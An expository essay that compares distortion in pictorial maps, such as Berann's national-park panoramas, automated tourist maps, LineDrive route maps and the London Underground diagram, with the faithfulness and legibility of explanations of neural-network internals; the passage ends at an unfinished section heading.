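# Legibility and fidelity in pictorial maps and in explanations of neural networks

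## What are a pictorial map and an explanation of a network's internals?

A pictorial map shows a place as a picture, usually viewed from above at an angle, with recognisable churches, bridges and mountains and a scale that varies across the sheet. An explanation of a neural network's internals describes, in words or a diagram, the steps by which this kind of machine-learning software turns its input into its output. The makers of both start from something too detailed to take in, leave most of it out, and alter some of what remains. The problem of how much alteration a reader can tolerate is much older in cartography than in the study of neural networks.

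### Maps and scale

The scale of a map is the ratio between a distance on the paper and the same distance on the ground. At 1:25,000, one centimetre of paper stands for 250 metres. On a map of a large part of the Earth, this ratio cannot hold everywhere, because the Earth is round and the paper is flat. For example, every point on the equator lies about 10,000 kilometres from the North Pole, so a map centred on the pole with true distances from it must place the equator on a circle of that radius. A flat circle of that radius is about 62,800 kilometres around, while the real equator is about 40,000, so the map stretches the equator by more than half. A cartographer can shift the error elsewhere but cannot remove it. Drawing the equator at its true length, for instance, shortens the lines that run to the pole.

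Over a single town, the distortion from the Earth's curvature is negligible. Ten kilometres from the centre, the same calculation gives an error of less than one part in a million. Any errors in the street lengths of a town view therefore come from the oblique viewpoint, which shrinks the far side of town, and from the artist's choices.

Topographic maps, which government agencies make from measurements of the land, stay closest to a single scale. In *Some Ways that Maps and Diagrams Communicate*, the psychologist Barbara Tversky (2000) contrasts them with maps for driving or tourism, where scale is often inconsistent. But topographic maps also depart from scale in places. At 1:50,000, a lane six metres wide would be about a tenth of a millimetre across, so cartographers draw it wider and may then have to move the houses beside it. They use the term generalisation for selecting, simplifying,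 enlarging and moving features.

The London Underground map takes generalisation much further. Its lines run only vertically, horizontally or diagonally, regardless of the tunnels' actual routes, and distances on it mean little. It keeps each line's general direction, stops and connections, which are most of what a passenger needs. Tversky judges that the distortions cause too few errors to create problems. Unlike this kind of diagram, a pictorial map preserves the look of the place. A common sort of tourist map shows the streets from directly above and the famous buildings from the front. No single viewpoint could produce that image, but visitors can use the street plan to reach a church and the drawing to recognise it.

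Pictorial maps are very old, and the ambitious ones have often relied on careful measurement. Jacopo de' Barbari's *View of Venice*, a woodcut of 1500 nearly three metres wide, shows the whole city from above, which nobody could see at the time. According to the Cleveland Museum of Art's *View of Venice* page, a large team of surveyors climbed towers and tall buildings to record small sections of the city. De' Barbari's design combined their partial views in a single, "though inconsistent", system of perspective. The scale is roughly 1:1,250 from east to west and 1:2,750 from north to south, so a centimetre of paper covers more than twice as much distance from north to south as from east to west.

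The form became popular again in North America after the Civil War. Artists walked the streets sketching buildings, then fitted the sketches onto a perspective frame of the street plan, as though seen from 2,000 or 3,000 feet up. The Library of Congress' *Panoramic Maps*, a guide to its collection, mentions a checklist of 1,726 such views of American and Canadian cities and describes them as "not generally drawn to scale". The largest is Camille Dry's *Pictorial St. Louis* of 1875, an atlas of 110 plates that would form a picture of about 9 by 24 feet if trimmed and joined. Dry drew every building in the area and identified 1,999 sites by name. The Library of Congress' *Pictorial St. Louis* (2022), an article on the atlas, quotes its preface, which describes a perspective built "from a correct survey of the city" and praises the work's "faithfulness and accuracy". The preface also includes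 a request that the public be lenient about any mistakes. In the twentieth century, the tradition took forms as different as MacDonald Gill's comic "Wonderground" map of 1914, which the Underground commissioned to encourage travel outside the rush hour, and the mountain panoramas of the Austrian painter Heinrich Berann.

### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The adjustable numbers are its weights. Training changes them by small steps, over a great many examples, until the outputs are good, and after that they normally stay fixed. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its activations, and these are different for every input. The basic unit is a neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

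$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are weights, $b$ is another trained number, and $a$ is the activation. A common choice for $\sigma$ replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and $b = 0$, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the activation rises to 1. Each part of a network, taken alone, is no more complicated than this example.

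Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step as

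$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the list after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the MLP term is the combined output of that layer's neurons. From the final list the model computes a probability for every token that might come next.

All of these numbers can be inspected, but nobody can simply read them. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that its researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but do not understand why those operations result in the behaviour. One difficulty is that the largest models have trillions of weights. The other is that the numbers have no labels, and the obvious way of labelling them, neuron by neuron, ran into difficulties early on. One neuron in a well-known image model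 responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three properties. The network can give each property its own direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the others, so that the first produces the activations (1, 0), the second (−0.5, 0.87) and the third (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has an activation of −0.5 for both the second and third properties, so they can't be told apart from that neuron alone. They can be told apart from both neurons together, as long as the properties seldom occur at once. Thousands of neurons allow far more directions that barely interfere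 with each other. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

In late 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, contends that researchers, himself included, misread the famous early examples. He estimates that in one open language model roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

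Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needs about twenty times as many neurons.

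These results weaken the claim that single neurons are meaningless, but they help much less in explaining why a model gave a certain answer. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the surviving 7.8% is 320 of 4,096 neurons. If that number recurs in each of several dozen layers, a complete account of one token includes thousands of neurons, and somebody still has to choose which ones to mention.

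### Features, circuits and explanations

Researchers who explain internals therefore look for larger or cleaner units. A feature is a pattern of activations that they take to stand for one property of the input, such as the colour blue or the presence of praise. It may be a single neuron, or a direction across many neurons like those in the example above. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing it should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Researchers who use neurons as their units have the same aim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons do as well as learned features on one important measure, how few units a description needs.

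A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. The standard example involves two attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. In a text that contains the name "Ada Lovelace", the first head marks each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" carries a record of having followed "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the second head uses that record to locate "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next word. Someone who knows this circuit can predict that the model will also continue a made-up name that has appeared only once in the text.

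An explanation of internals puts such pieces together to show how the network processed its input, which a list of the most important input words does not do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents its explanations as attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt. The original hope was for a nearly complete survey. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the Anthropic team's long-term agenda as "fully understanding the mechanisms" of these models by breaking them into interpretable parts. He adds that over the past year the team's priorities have moved substantially towards research of more immediate use for safety, including work that describes models at other levels of detail.

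### Legibility, fidelity and being convincing

Two qualities matter in both fields. Legibility is how easily the intended reader can recognise, follow and use a representation. A map is legible if a visitor can find the cathedral with it, and an explanation is legible if an engineer can follow it from input to output without getting lost. Fidelity is how closely the representation matches the thing it represents, and it means little until someone names the respect in which the two should match. The Underground map has high fidelity in the order of stations and low fidelity in the distances between them. A circuit diagram might likewise be right about which parts of a network matter and wrong about how much each contributes. (Machine-learning papers sometimes use "fidelity" more narrowly, for how often a simple stand-in model reaches the same decisions as the original.)

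An explanation of a network most needs fidelity to the computation that the network actually carries out, which is called faithfulness. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating the two. Their simplest example is a system with an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each decision. These justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system decided. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it. They suggest this may be the worst case, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024),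 in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, also worry that false but convincing explanations produce unsupported confidence.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People with this tool would make better decisions, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer. A panel of readers cannot certify that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that readers who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

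Maps can also be plausible and false. Some early European publishers used one stock view to represent several different cities. Each print was legible, but buyers could not tell from it that the streets were invented unless they already knew the city.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information, and it will be wrong for some inputs. They call the strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask the field for a formal way to determine when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. Passengers on the Underground make a similar judgment informally. They rely on the map for connections, but those who know the city do not trust it for walking distances. The map is still good even though its distances are wrong, which raises the question of whether an explanation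 can be good even if it is wrong about the computation.

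## How do pictorial mapmakers distort scale, and what do they leave intact?

Some of the best-documented distortions in pictorial mapping are by the Austrian panorama painter Heinrich Berann (1915–1999). He painted North Cascades (1987), Yosemite (1989), Yellowstone (1991) and Denali (1994) for the US National Park Service. In *A View From On High*, Patterson (2000) compared these paintings with topographic maps and computer models to work out how far Berann had enlarged, turned or moved the land. Patterson was a Park Service cartographer and wrote the article as a tribute, which may have biased his view of whether the distortions were justified more than it biased his measurements.

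Berann never studied cartography, but he worked from survey data, so he generally knew where things were before he moved them. He marked out the area on a topographic map, drew lines of sight from an imagined viewpoint, and used them to sketch the terrain in perspective by hand. He took the detail of cliffs and forests from aerial photographs. In his 1968 article *Aus meiner Panorama Werkstätte* ("From my panorama workshop"), Berann describes a panorama of Mount Everest for which his map showed most of the surrounding mountains only in rough outline. He could not identify them in his photographs, and could paint the area accurately only after a cartographer came back from Nepal and lent him a complete set of pictures.

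### Bending the ground

A painter who chooses a low viewpoint can show the horizon and sky, but the nearest mountains hide what is behind them. Raising the viewpoint reveals the valleys but removes the horizon, and the picture starts to look like an ordinary map. Berann showed both the valleys and the horizon by bending the ground. He tilted the landscape towards the viewer, so that the foreground and middle distance look almost like a map, and about two thirds of the way into the scene he curved it away to meet the horizon. Airline passengers get a similar view when they look straight down and then slowly raise their eyes.

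He also varied the perspective, meaning how quickly things shrink with distance. Yosemite has very little, because more would have made the peaks along the Sierra Nevada crest too small to tell apart. North Cascades has more, which widened the view enough to include Seattle and Vancouver Island. He skewed that view south to take in Mount Rainier, the mountain that millions of people around Seattle know best.

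These choices affect the whole picture, but Jenny et al. (2011) point out that from any viewpoint, some important features will be foreshortened, hidden or turned the wrong way. Panorama painters deal with this by deforming the land locally. Berann's clients had come to expect these deformations. When he explained that nobody could see a mountain from all four sides at once, they said they knew, and that this was why they had come to him.

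### Enlarging a summit without making a spike

Vertical exaggeration multiplies heights by more than horizontal distances. Mapmakers need it because a 100-metre hill that looks substantial from its foot almost vanishes from the air. Berann typically exaggerated heights by a factor of 1.5 to 4, using more for flat country and for views of large areas. In the Denali panorama, the factor is about 2 throughout. Patterson found that the panorama also enlarges the summit of Mount McKinley (Denali) to about twice the scale of the surrounding terrain in all three dimensions.

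Berann could have made the summit just as tall by stretching it upwards only, but that would have changed its shape. Imagine a cone-shaped peak 1 kilometre high and 2 kilometres across, with sides at 45 degrees. If the painter doubles every height in the scene, its sides steepen to 63 degrees. If he then doubles the height of this one peak again, it stands 4 kilometres high on the same base, with sides at 76 degrees. Patterson calls this "spiking", and says that it affects very tall summits with little surface area, such as the Matterhorn. If the painter instead takes the peak after the first doubling and enlarges it twofold in every direction, it also reaches 4 kilometres. Its base is now 4 kilometres across, though, and its sides stay at 63 degrees. The rule is

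$$\tan\theta' = \frac{v}{h}\tan\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the true slope, $\theta'$ the painted slope, $v$ the factor applied to heights and $h$ the factor applied to widths. Enlarging both by the same factor leaves the slope alone.

The base of the enlarged peak covers four times its former area on a sheet of the same size, so something nearby has to shrink. According to Patterson, Berann usually kept the shrunken terrain, but mainly as a link between the landmarks. Viewers can see that there is land between two peaks, but they cannot judge how much.

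Berann chose which terrain to shrink based on who the map was for. For winter sports maps, he shrank the rocky summits and enlarged the slopes below to make room for the runs, lifts and symbols. For summer maps, he compressed the slopes and meadows and let the cliffs dominate, reasoning that hikers see gentle ground strongly foreshortened anyway. His 1968 article shows both versions beside a drawing of the same mountain in its actual proportions.

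### Turning, widening and moving

Berann's Yellowstone panorama shows the view to the south, with the Teton Range on the horizon. The range runs from north to south, so an accurate view would show it end-on, as a small bump. Berann enlarged it and turned it by 55 degrees to show the east face familiar from photographs. At that angle, a line of peaks shows about 82% of its length (the sine of 55 degrees). In the Denali panorama, he turned the summit of Mount McKinley by about 20 degrees because its North and South Peaks were otherwise hard to tell apart.

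Yosemite Valley is narrow and full of things that visitors want to find. Patterson reports that Berann widened it by 220 percent, which, taken literally, means a little over three times its real width. This made room for the roads, campgrounds and lodges. Berann also straightened the valley's bends slightly so that viewers could see past El Capitan and the other great rocks to the valley floor. Mason (2018), in *Gorgeous Panoramic Paintings of National Parks Now Online*, adds that Berann painted El Capitan and Half Dome much taller than they are and the waterfalls much longer.

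Buildings had to be enlarged even more, because a lodge drawn to scale in a view of the whole park would be a speck. Measured against a map, the Old Faithful Lodge in the Yellowstone painting would be 1.2 kilometres long. (Mason gives the same length for the Old Faithful Inn, a different building, so one of the two accounts probably has the wrong name.)

Mapmakers make some changes for reasons other than legibility. In North Cascades, Berann moved the Olympic Mountains about 80 kilometres south, where they line up with the upper Skagit River valley and give the picture a central axis. Patterson attributes this kind of move to composition alone. Omissions can also serve a map's sponsor rather than its reader. Patterson doubts that many sponsors of tourist maps would agree to show clear-cut forests, power lines or landfills, all of which an aerial photograph would show.

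### From a painter's judgment to a program

Much of what Berann did counts as generalisation. Roth, Brewer and Stryker (2011) define its operations in *A typology of operators for maintaining legible map designs at multiple scales*. Simplification removes detail from a shape, and displacement moves a feature away from its neighbours so that they don't collide. Exaggeration enlarges part of a feature to keep or stress a characteristic of it. Cartographers have never agreed on the full list. Roth, Brewer and Stryker found seventeen operations in the typologies they compared, and only simplification appeared in all of them.

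They also separate an operation from the algorithm that carries it out. "Simplify this line" is an operation, and keeping every fifth point along the line is one algorithm for it. Berann could work by eye, but a computer program requires an algorithm. In *Automatic Generation of Tourist Maps*, Grabler, Agrawala and colleagues (2008) describe a program that makes illustrated city maps, which they tried on 6,227 buildings in downtown San Francisco. The program scores every building for importance, then gives the important ones more detail and space.

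The importance of a building is a weighted sum of three kinds of score:

- **Semantic** scores reflect what a place means to people. The program takes them from three travel websites, averaging the star ratings that users gave. It found 1,257 such landmarks in the San Francisco data.
- **Visual** scores measure how much a building stands out from its neighbours in wall colour, height and complexity of shape.
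- **Structural** scores are higher for buildings near important junctions and squares, since psychologists have found that people learning a new city tend to notice buildings there.

For each visual property, the program compares the building's value $x$ with those of all other buildings within 50 metres:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|x - \text{med}(x)|}{\text{med}(|x - \text{med}(x)|)}$$

"Med" is the median, the middle value when the neighbours' values are put in order. The top of the fraction is the building's distance from the local median, and the bottom is a typical neighbour's distance from it. Suppose five neighbours are 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13 metres tall. The median is 10. The neighbours' distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 3, and the median of those is 2. A 30-metre building scores 20 / 2 = 10, while a 14-metre one scores 2. If the neighbours were ten times as tall, from 80 to 130 metres,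 the 30-metre building would score 3.5 because it is unusually low.

The median also keeps a single outlier from distorting the comparison. If a 200-metre tower replaced the 13-metre neighbour, the average height would rise from about 10 metres to 48, but both medians, and so all the scores, would stay the same.

Like many hand-drawn tourist maps, the program's maps show streets from directly above and buildings at an angle. Patterson (2005) explains in *Looking Closer*, a guide to making bird's-eye views, that the angle helps because people recognise a building by the doors, windows and siding on its walls, and few could identify it from the outline of its ground plan. In one of the program's two drawing modes, each building gets its own projection, chosen to show its street front.

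Next the program widens the roads, which shrinks the blocks between them, so it has to fit the buildings into less room. It uses four operations to do this. Simplification merges parallel walls that are close together, and it simplifies less important buildings more. Displacement slides a building along its street or away from it. Deformation, which here means scaling, shrinks some buildings more than others. Removal deletes a building. The program leaves about 7% of the buildings unsimplified because their walls or roofs slope too much for the method. The Transamerica Pyramid is one of them, and Grabler and colleagues argue that such buildings are usually landmarks that ought to keep their shape anyway.

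The program chooses a layout by simulated annealing, a trial-and-error search. It picks a building at random, then moves, rescales, removes or restores it, and scores the resulting block. Simulated annealing keeps every change that improves the score. To avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, often at first and more rarely as the search goes on. A layout loses points if buildings overlap, leave the block, disappear or differ in scale from their neighbours, or if an important building shrinks a lot. It also loses points if a building moves away from its street, falls out of line with the others there, or changes its place in their order.

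These last penalties are the closest the program comes to specifying what a tourist map should leave unchanged. Sizes and distances can change a good deal, but a building should stay on its street and between the same neighbours. However, the program weighs all of these penalties against each other, so it can violate any of these preferences if the alternatives score worse.

Around Grace Cathedral, the process uncovered two streets, California and Clay, that buildings had hidden in the undistorted view, and it kept the overall structure of the block. Grabler and colleagues concede that some conflicts, such as overlaps, may remain, and that their maps do not match the best hand-drawn ones. They compared the maps side by side and did not test them on tourists. The scores also make size ambiguous, since a restaurant may look large on such a map because it is large, has good reviews or stands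 on a busy corner, and the map does not show which.

### When appearance wins

Most makers of tourist maps lack Berann's patience and don't use a scoring function. *A survey of the visual design of cartographic and other elements* (Airikka and Masoodian, 2019) examined 35 city maps published by USE-IT, a non-commercial network that makes free maps for young travellers. Local people design the maps, and USE-IT requires them to be professional visual designers but doesn't require training in cartography. Airikka and Masoodian criticize illustrated tourist maps for often aiming more at looking good than at good cartography.

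Some of the faults involved scale. Some maps had no scale bar, and on others the bar was hard to interpret or seemed plainly wrong. Some buildings were badly out of proportion or faced in confusing directions. Decorative drawings sometimes covered information a traveller might need, and eye-catching colours and patterns were left out of the legend. Airikka and Masoodian think such mistakes are likely to make readers distrust the whole map.

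Airikka and Masoodian relied on their own judgment as designers and did not count how many maps had each fault. Their survey therefore shows what goes wrong, but not how often, or how many travellers got lost. They conclude that a map can be personal and stylised and still work, provided that its designers are moderate and save expressive drawing for elements that clearly represent something.

A misleading scale bar is a different kind of fault from a lodge drawn as if it were 1.2 kilometres long. Hardly anyone will measure the lodge from its drawing, but a scale bar is only for measuring, so readers who trust a wrong one will get wrong distances.

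### What survives, and whether it is enough

Order usually survives, because most of these distortions are stretches. If three lodges stand 0, 1 and 2 kilometres from one side of a valley, and a painter makes the valley three times as wide, they appear at 0, 3 and 6. The distances are wrong, but a visitor who walks across will still pass the lodges in the order shown. Adjacency, or which things are next to which, usually survives too, because shrinking the land between two landmarks does not put a third one there.

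Characteristic shapes survive too. Patterson notes that individual peaks of the Tetons are recognisable in the Yellowstone panorama, despite the haze and the stylised painting. Brown and Samavati (2017), in *Real-Time Panorama Maps*, found that Berann also kept the relative heights of mountains in that painting. Grand Teton rises 1,990 metres above its surroundings and Mount Sheridan 925 metres above a nearby lake. Berann painted Mount Sheridan about half as tall as Grand Teton, although it is much closer to the viewer. Normal perspective would have made the distant Tetons look far too small by comparison, so enlarging them partly corrected that distortion. The check is rough and covers only a handful of mountains, and the doubled summit of Mount McKinley shows that Berann did not always preserve relative heights.

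Compass directions and positions are less reliable. The Yellowstone picture correctly places the Tetons in the south but rotates the range by 55 degrees. Brown and Samavati wrote software that imitates Berann's style, but they left out his rotations and relocations because they thought users who can change the view should get an accurate model of the terrain.

Cartographers have objected to Berann's liberties for decades. One topographer told him his panoramas were made for "topographic illiterates". Berann replied that the criticism started from a false premise, because a topographic map is a measured and often quite abstract ground plan, while a panorama conveys the visual impression of a landscape and follows different rules. He admitted that some distortion was unavoidable, since a panorama often serves as advertising rather than as a correct rendering of the land, but said he tried to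 satisfy his clients without distorting the landscape excessively.

Later critics have mostly accepted that division of labour. The essay *Seeing the “perfect world” through Heinrich Berann’s Panorama Map of the Alps*, by a cartographer who admires him, says that his maps would "fail dramatically" for measuring distances and do not meet the usual criteria of geometric accuracy, but calls them a benchmark for giving people a sense of where things are. MapCarte, a series on map design, describes the panoramas as hideously distorted in scale, but says the distortions work superbly if the aim is to communicate the beauty of a landscape.

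Patterson defends the hardest case, the rotated Tetons, which he says would otherwise seem a "breach of cartographic ethics". He argues that the range is only a reference landmark in the background, much like the north arrow on a conventional map. A north arrow doesn't have to resemble anything on the ground, and the Tetons need only be recognisable and in roughly the right part of the picture.

The comparison is fair with regard to purpose, but readers can see that a north arrow is a symbol. The Tetons look like part of the landscape, and a viewer cannot tell from the painting that their status differs from that of the lake in front of them. The defence also does not cover the summit of Mount McKinley, which Berann rotated even though it is the main subject of its panorama. There Patterson says only that Berann rotated primary landmarks with greater discretion, by about 20 degrees instead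 of 55.

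## Does the distortion help map readers, and when does it mislead them?

Whether Berann's distortions are justified depends partly on how people use his pictures. Experiments could test this, but very few have used pictorial maps. The evidence that distortion helps comes mostly from perspective trail maps, tablet maps with realistic buildings, and simplified driving directions. The evidence that it misleads is stronger, but almost all of it comes from transit diagrams like the London Underground map.

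### Matching the map to the ground

The closest thing to a test of a panorama is Schobesberger and Patterson's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of 2D vs. 3D Trailhead Maps*. In September 2006, trailhead signs in Zion National Park, Utah, alternated daily between a conventional map, drawn from directly overhead, and a perspective view of the same terrain. Patterson, the cartographer who measured Berann's panoramas, wanted to know whether perspective maps were worth making, since they cost about twice as much. Schobesberger stopped hikers about halfway along two trails, asked what they remembered from the sign, and had them mark their position on a paper copy of the kind of map they had seen.

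In 185 usable interviews, hikers with the perspective map generally marked their position more accurately than those with the conventional map, and the advantage was largest among women and people over 60. But they did not remember significantly more, averaging 6.14 out of a possible 20.75 points on the recall questions, against 5.79 for the conventional map group. The perspective view seems to have helped hikers match the map to the landscape in front of them, but not to learn much more about the trail.

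Hikers' preferences did not match their performance. The perspective map was preferred by 48% and the conventional one by 47%, and the over-60s, who were much more accurate with the perspective map, preferred the conventional one. Of the passers-by, 50% looked at the perspective map and 45% at the conventional one. Schobesberger watched 827 people, and if about half passed each map, this difference could easily be chance.

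The paper mentions no enlarged summits or rotated ranges, so its results support only the oblique viewpoint, which is one feature of a Berann panorama.

Realistic drawings of individual landmarks have done less well in recent tests. Kapaj and colleagues (2023), in *How does the design of landmarks on a mobile map influence wayfinding*, had 22 members of the Swiss Armed Forces walk a one-kilometre route through an unfamiliar residential area with a map on a tablet. Half saw five important buildings as realistic 3D models, and the other half saw plain outlines of the ground plans. The researchers expected the models to be easier to match with the real buildings and so to help people learn the area, but both groups learned about the same amount. People who spent more time looking at their surroundings learned more, but the realistic models did not make people look around more. With only eleven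 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and trained navigators may need less help than tourists.

Another real-world experiment, *The influence of landmark visualization style on task performance, visual attention*, also found no significant overall effect of drawing style on how well people later recognised landmarks, but the effect depended on how long they had looked at the landmarks and the surroundings.

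Realism may help with some tasks and hinder others. Kapaj and colleagues describe a laboratory study from 2017 in which people used either a photorealistic 3D display or a flat map. Those with the 3D display were better at working out where they were and at choosing a direction at complicated junctions. They were worse at reading and memorising the map, possibly because it contained too much detail.

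The review *Landmarks in wayfinding* reports an eye-tracking experiment with a tourist map of Zurich. People who correctly marked the square they were in had looked more at the helpful landmark symbols than those who got it wrong. The symbols may have helped them, or people who are good at reading maps may simply know where to look.

These experiments provide some evidence that pictures help people work out where they are, but little evidence that pictures help them remember a place. None compared landmarks drawn at different sizes, so the experiments don't show whether painting a lodge as if it were 1.2 kilometres long helps map readers.

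### Stretching the short roads

Driving directions are a simpler case of varying the scale on purpose. Suppose a 50-mile route runs straight across an image 600 pixels wide. At a constant scale, each mile gets 12 pixels, so a street a tenth of a mile long is about one pixel long. The turns at the start and end of the trip, which are usually the hard ones, disappear.

*Rendering Effective Route Maps* (Agrawala and Stolte, 2001) describes LineDrive, a program that lengthens short roads until they are visible and shortens long ones. It also straightens roads and opens up tight turns. It arranges the result with simulated annealing, a trial-and-error search also used in the tourist-map program that Agrawala later helped to write.

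LineDrive's designers chose what to distort by asking what a driver needs. Psychologists had found that people think of a route as a series of turns. At each turn, a driver needs the name of the next road and whether to go left or right, while the road's exact length and angle matter much less. LineDrive is therefore designed to avoid showing a right turn as a left or making two roads cross that don't, and to keep shorter roads looking shorter than longer ones. In a test on 7,727 routes, 0.3% of the web-page-sized maps contained a false intersection and 0.2% lacked a real one. A more common fault was a road less than 10 pixels long, which appeared in 5.4% of maps.

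Tversky suggests that such maps may be easier to read because they distort places in ways similar to people's mental pictures. She argues that these mental pictures also leave things out, straighten them, exaggerate them and mix perspectives, sometimes so inconsistently that no real place could match. She reports no test of this idea, but sketch maps give it some support. Agrawala and Stolte show one drawn by a person who had seen neither computer version of the route, and it exaggerates the short roads much as LineDrive does. They also cite Tversky and Lee, who found that hand-drawn route maps concentrate on the roads and the direction of each turn.

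Users liked the maps. LineDrive served more than 150,000 of them in a public trial between October 2000 and March 2001, and 2,242 people filled in a feedback form. Of these, 55.6% said they would use LineDrive maps instead of standard directions, and 43.5% said they would use both together. Only 20 (0.9%) wanted to stay with standard directions alone.

The trial collected volunteers' opinions but did not time drivers or count their wrong turns. The results for older hikers at Zion are a reason not to treat preference as a measure of performance. I would put more weight on the 43.5% who wanted both kinds of map.

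Agrawala and Stolte explain that the map is little help to a driver who strays from the route, because it leaves out almost everything else. Drivers are most likely to stray near the destination, where the area is unfamiliar and they may be looking for parking. Agrawala and Stolte's website therefore included a standard map of that area.

LineDrive maps also print each road's real distance beside it, so drivers can check their progress on the odometer instead of judging it from the drawing. Agrawala and Stolte tried a sketchy, hand-drawn line style to hint that the map was not to scale, but they did not test whether drivers understood this.

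### Choosing the route that looks shorter

The Underground map prints no distances, and passengers often have to choose between two or more routes. Guo (2011), in *Mind the map!*, asked whether they choose by real travel time or by length on the map. The two can differ greatly, since the correlation between real and drawn distances is only 0.22 (a perfect match would be 1).

Guo used a survey of more than 250,000 Underground trips made between 1998 and 2005, which recorded where passengers entered, changed trains and left. He measured the length of every link between stations on the map, and took real travel times from a computer model that London's transport authority used for planning. The survey did not record which other paths passengers had considered, so he reconstructed plausible alternatives. After he removed trips with only one realistic path, and others he could not use, the preprint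 of his paper has 18,894 trips between 2,240 pairs of stations, with an average of 3.5 possible paths per pair.

He then fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard way of estimating how much each property of an option affects people's choices. The model gives each path $i$ a score $V_i$, which is a weighted sum of its properties, such as minutes on the train, minutes of walking and number of changes. The probability that a passenger takes path $i$ is

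$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the available paths. The fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the choices people made. A negative weight means that passengers avoid paths with more of that property.

Guo fitted the model twice. In the version without any information from the map, each extra minute on the train had a weight of −0.554. When he added each path's length on the map and its number of stations, that weight shrank to −0.169. If two paths are identical except that one takes two minutes longer on the train, the first model predicts that about 25% of passengers would take the slower path. The second predicts about 42%, provided the two paths are equally long on the map and have the same number of stations. Much of the effect that the first model attributed to travel time may therefore have come from how the map was drawn.

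Guo compared the two influences using elasticities, the percentage change in a path's chance of being chosen for each 1% change in its map length or travel time. The elasticity was −0.0416 for map length and −0.0194 for travel time, so map length had about twice as much influence. Experience reduced this ratio from 2.10 for first-time users to 1.69 for people who rode at least five days a week.

Guo concludes that passengers often trust the map more than their own experience, but the results support a weaker claim. Both elasticities are tiny. Making a path look 10% longer lowers its chance of being chosen by about 0.4%. This is partly due to the formula, because a path that nearly everyone already takes can't gain or lose many passengers in percentage terms. The travel times also came from a planning model, not from passengers' own journeys. Someone who rides every day may know one path very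 well and never have tried the other, in which case they have no experience of the other path to weigh against the map.

The way the map draws interchanges also seems to affect where passengers change trains. Victoria and Oxford Circus each appear as a simple dot, although they are among the most crowded places on the network to change. Baker Street appears as two stations joined by a link, which makes the change look longer. Guo estimates that the dots lead to about 500 to 1,000 extra changes per weekday at each of the two busy stations. That is at most about 2% of the passengers who change there.

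A strike in February 2014 provided evidence about regular passengers. The two-day walkout closed 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) tracked individual commuters by their travel card numbers before, during and after the strike. Some of them kept their new routes once the stations reopened, which suggests that the new routes were better. These lasting changes were more common among people who lived where the map is more distorted.

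This helps explain how Guo's frequent users could still depend on the map. A commuter can take a poor route for years without finding out, because the daily trip provides no information about the alternative. But the map was not the only reason for poor routes. Commuters on slower lines were also more likely to switch, according to a University of Cambridge summary. Areas with a more distorted map may also differ in other ways, so evidence from the strike does not prove that the distortion caused the bad choices.

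Tversky judged that the Underground map's distortions cause too few errors to create problems, which is still defensible for passengers who only need to arrive. They do arrive, because the map shows the connections correctly, but some take longer than necessary and would have no reason to report an error.

### Redrawing the map on purpose

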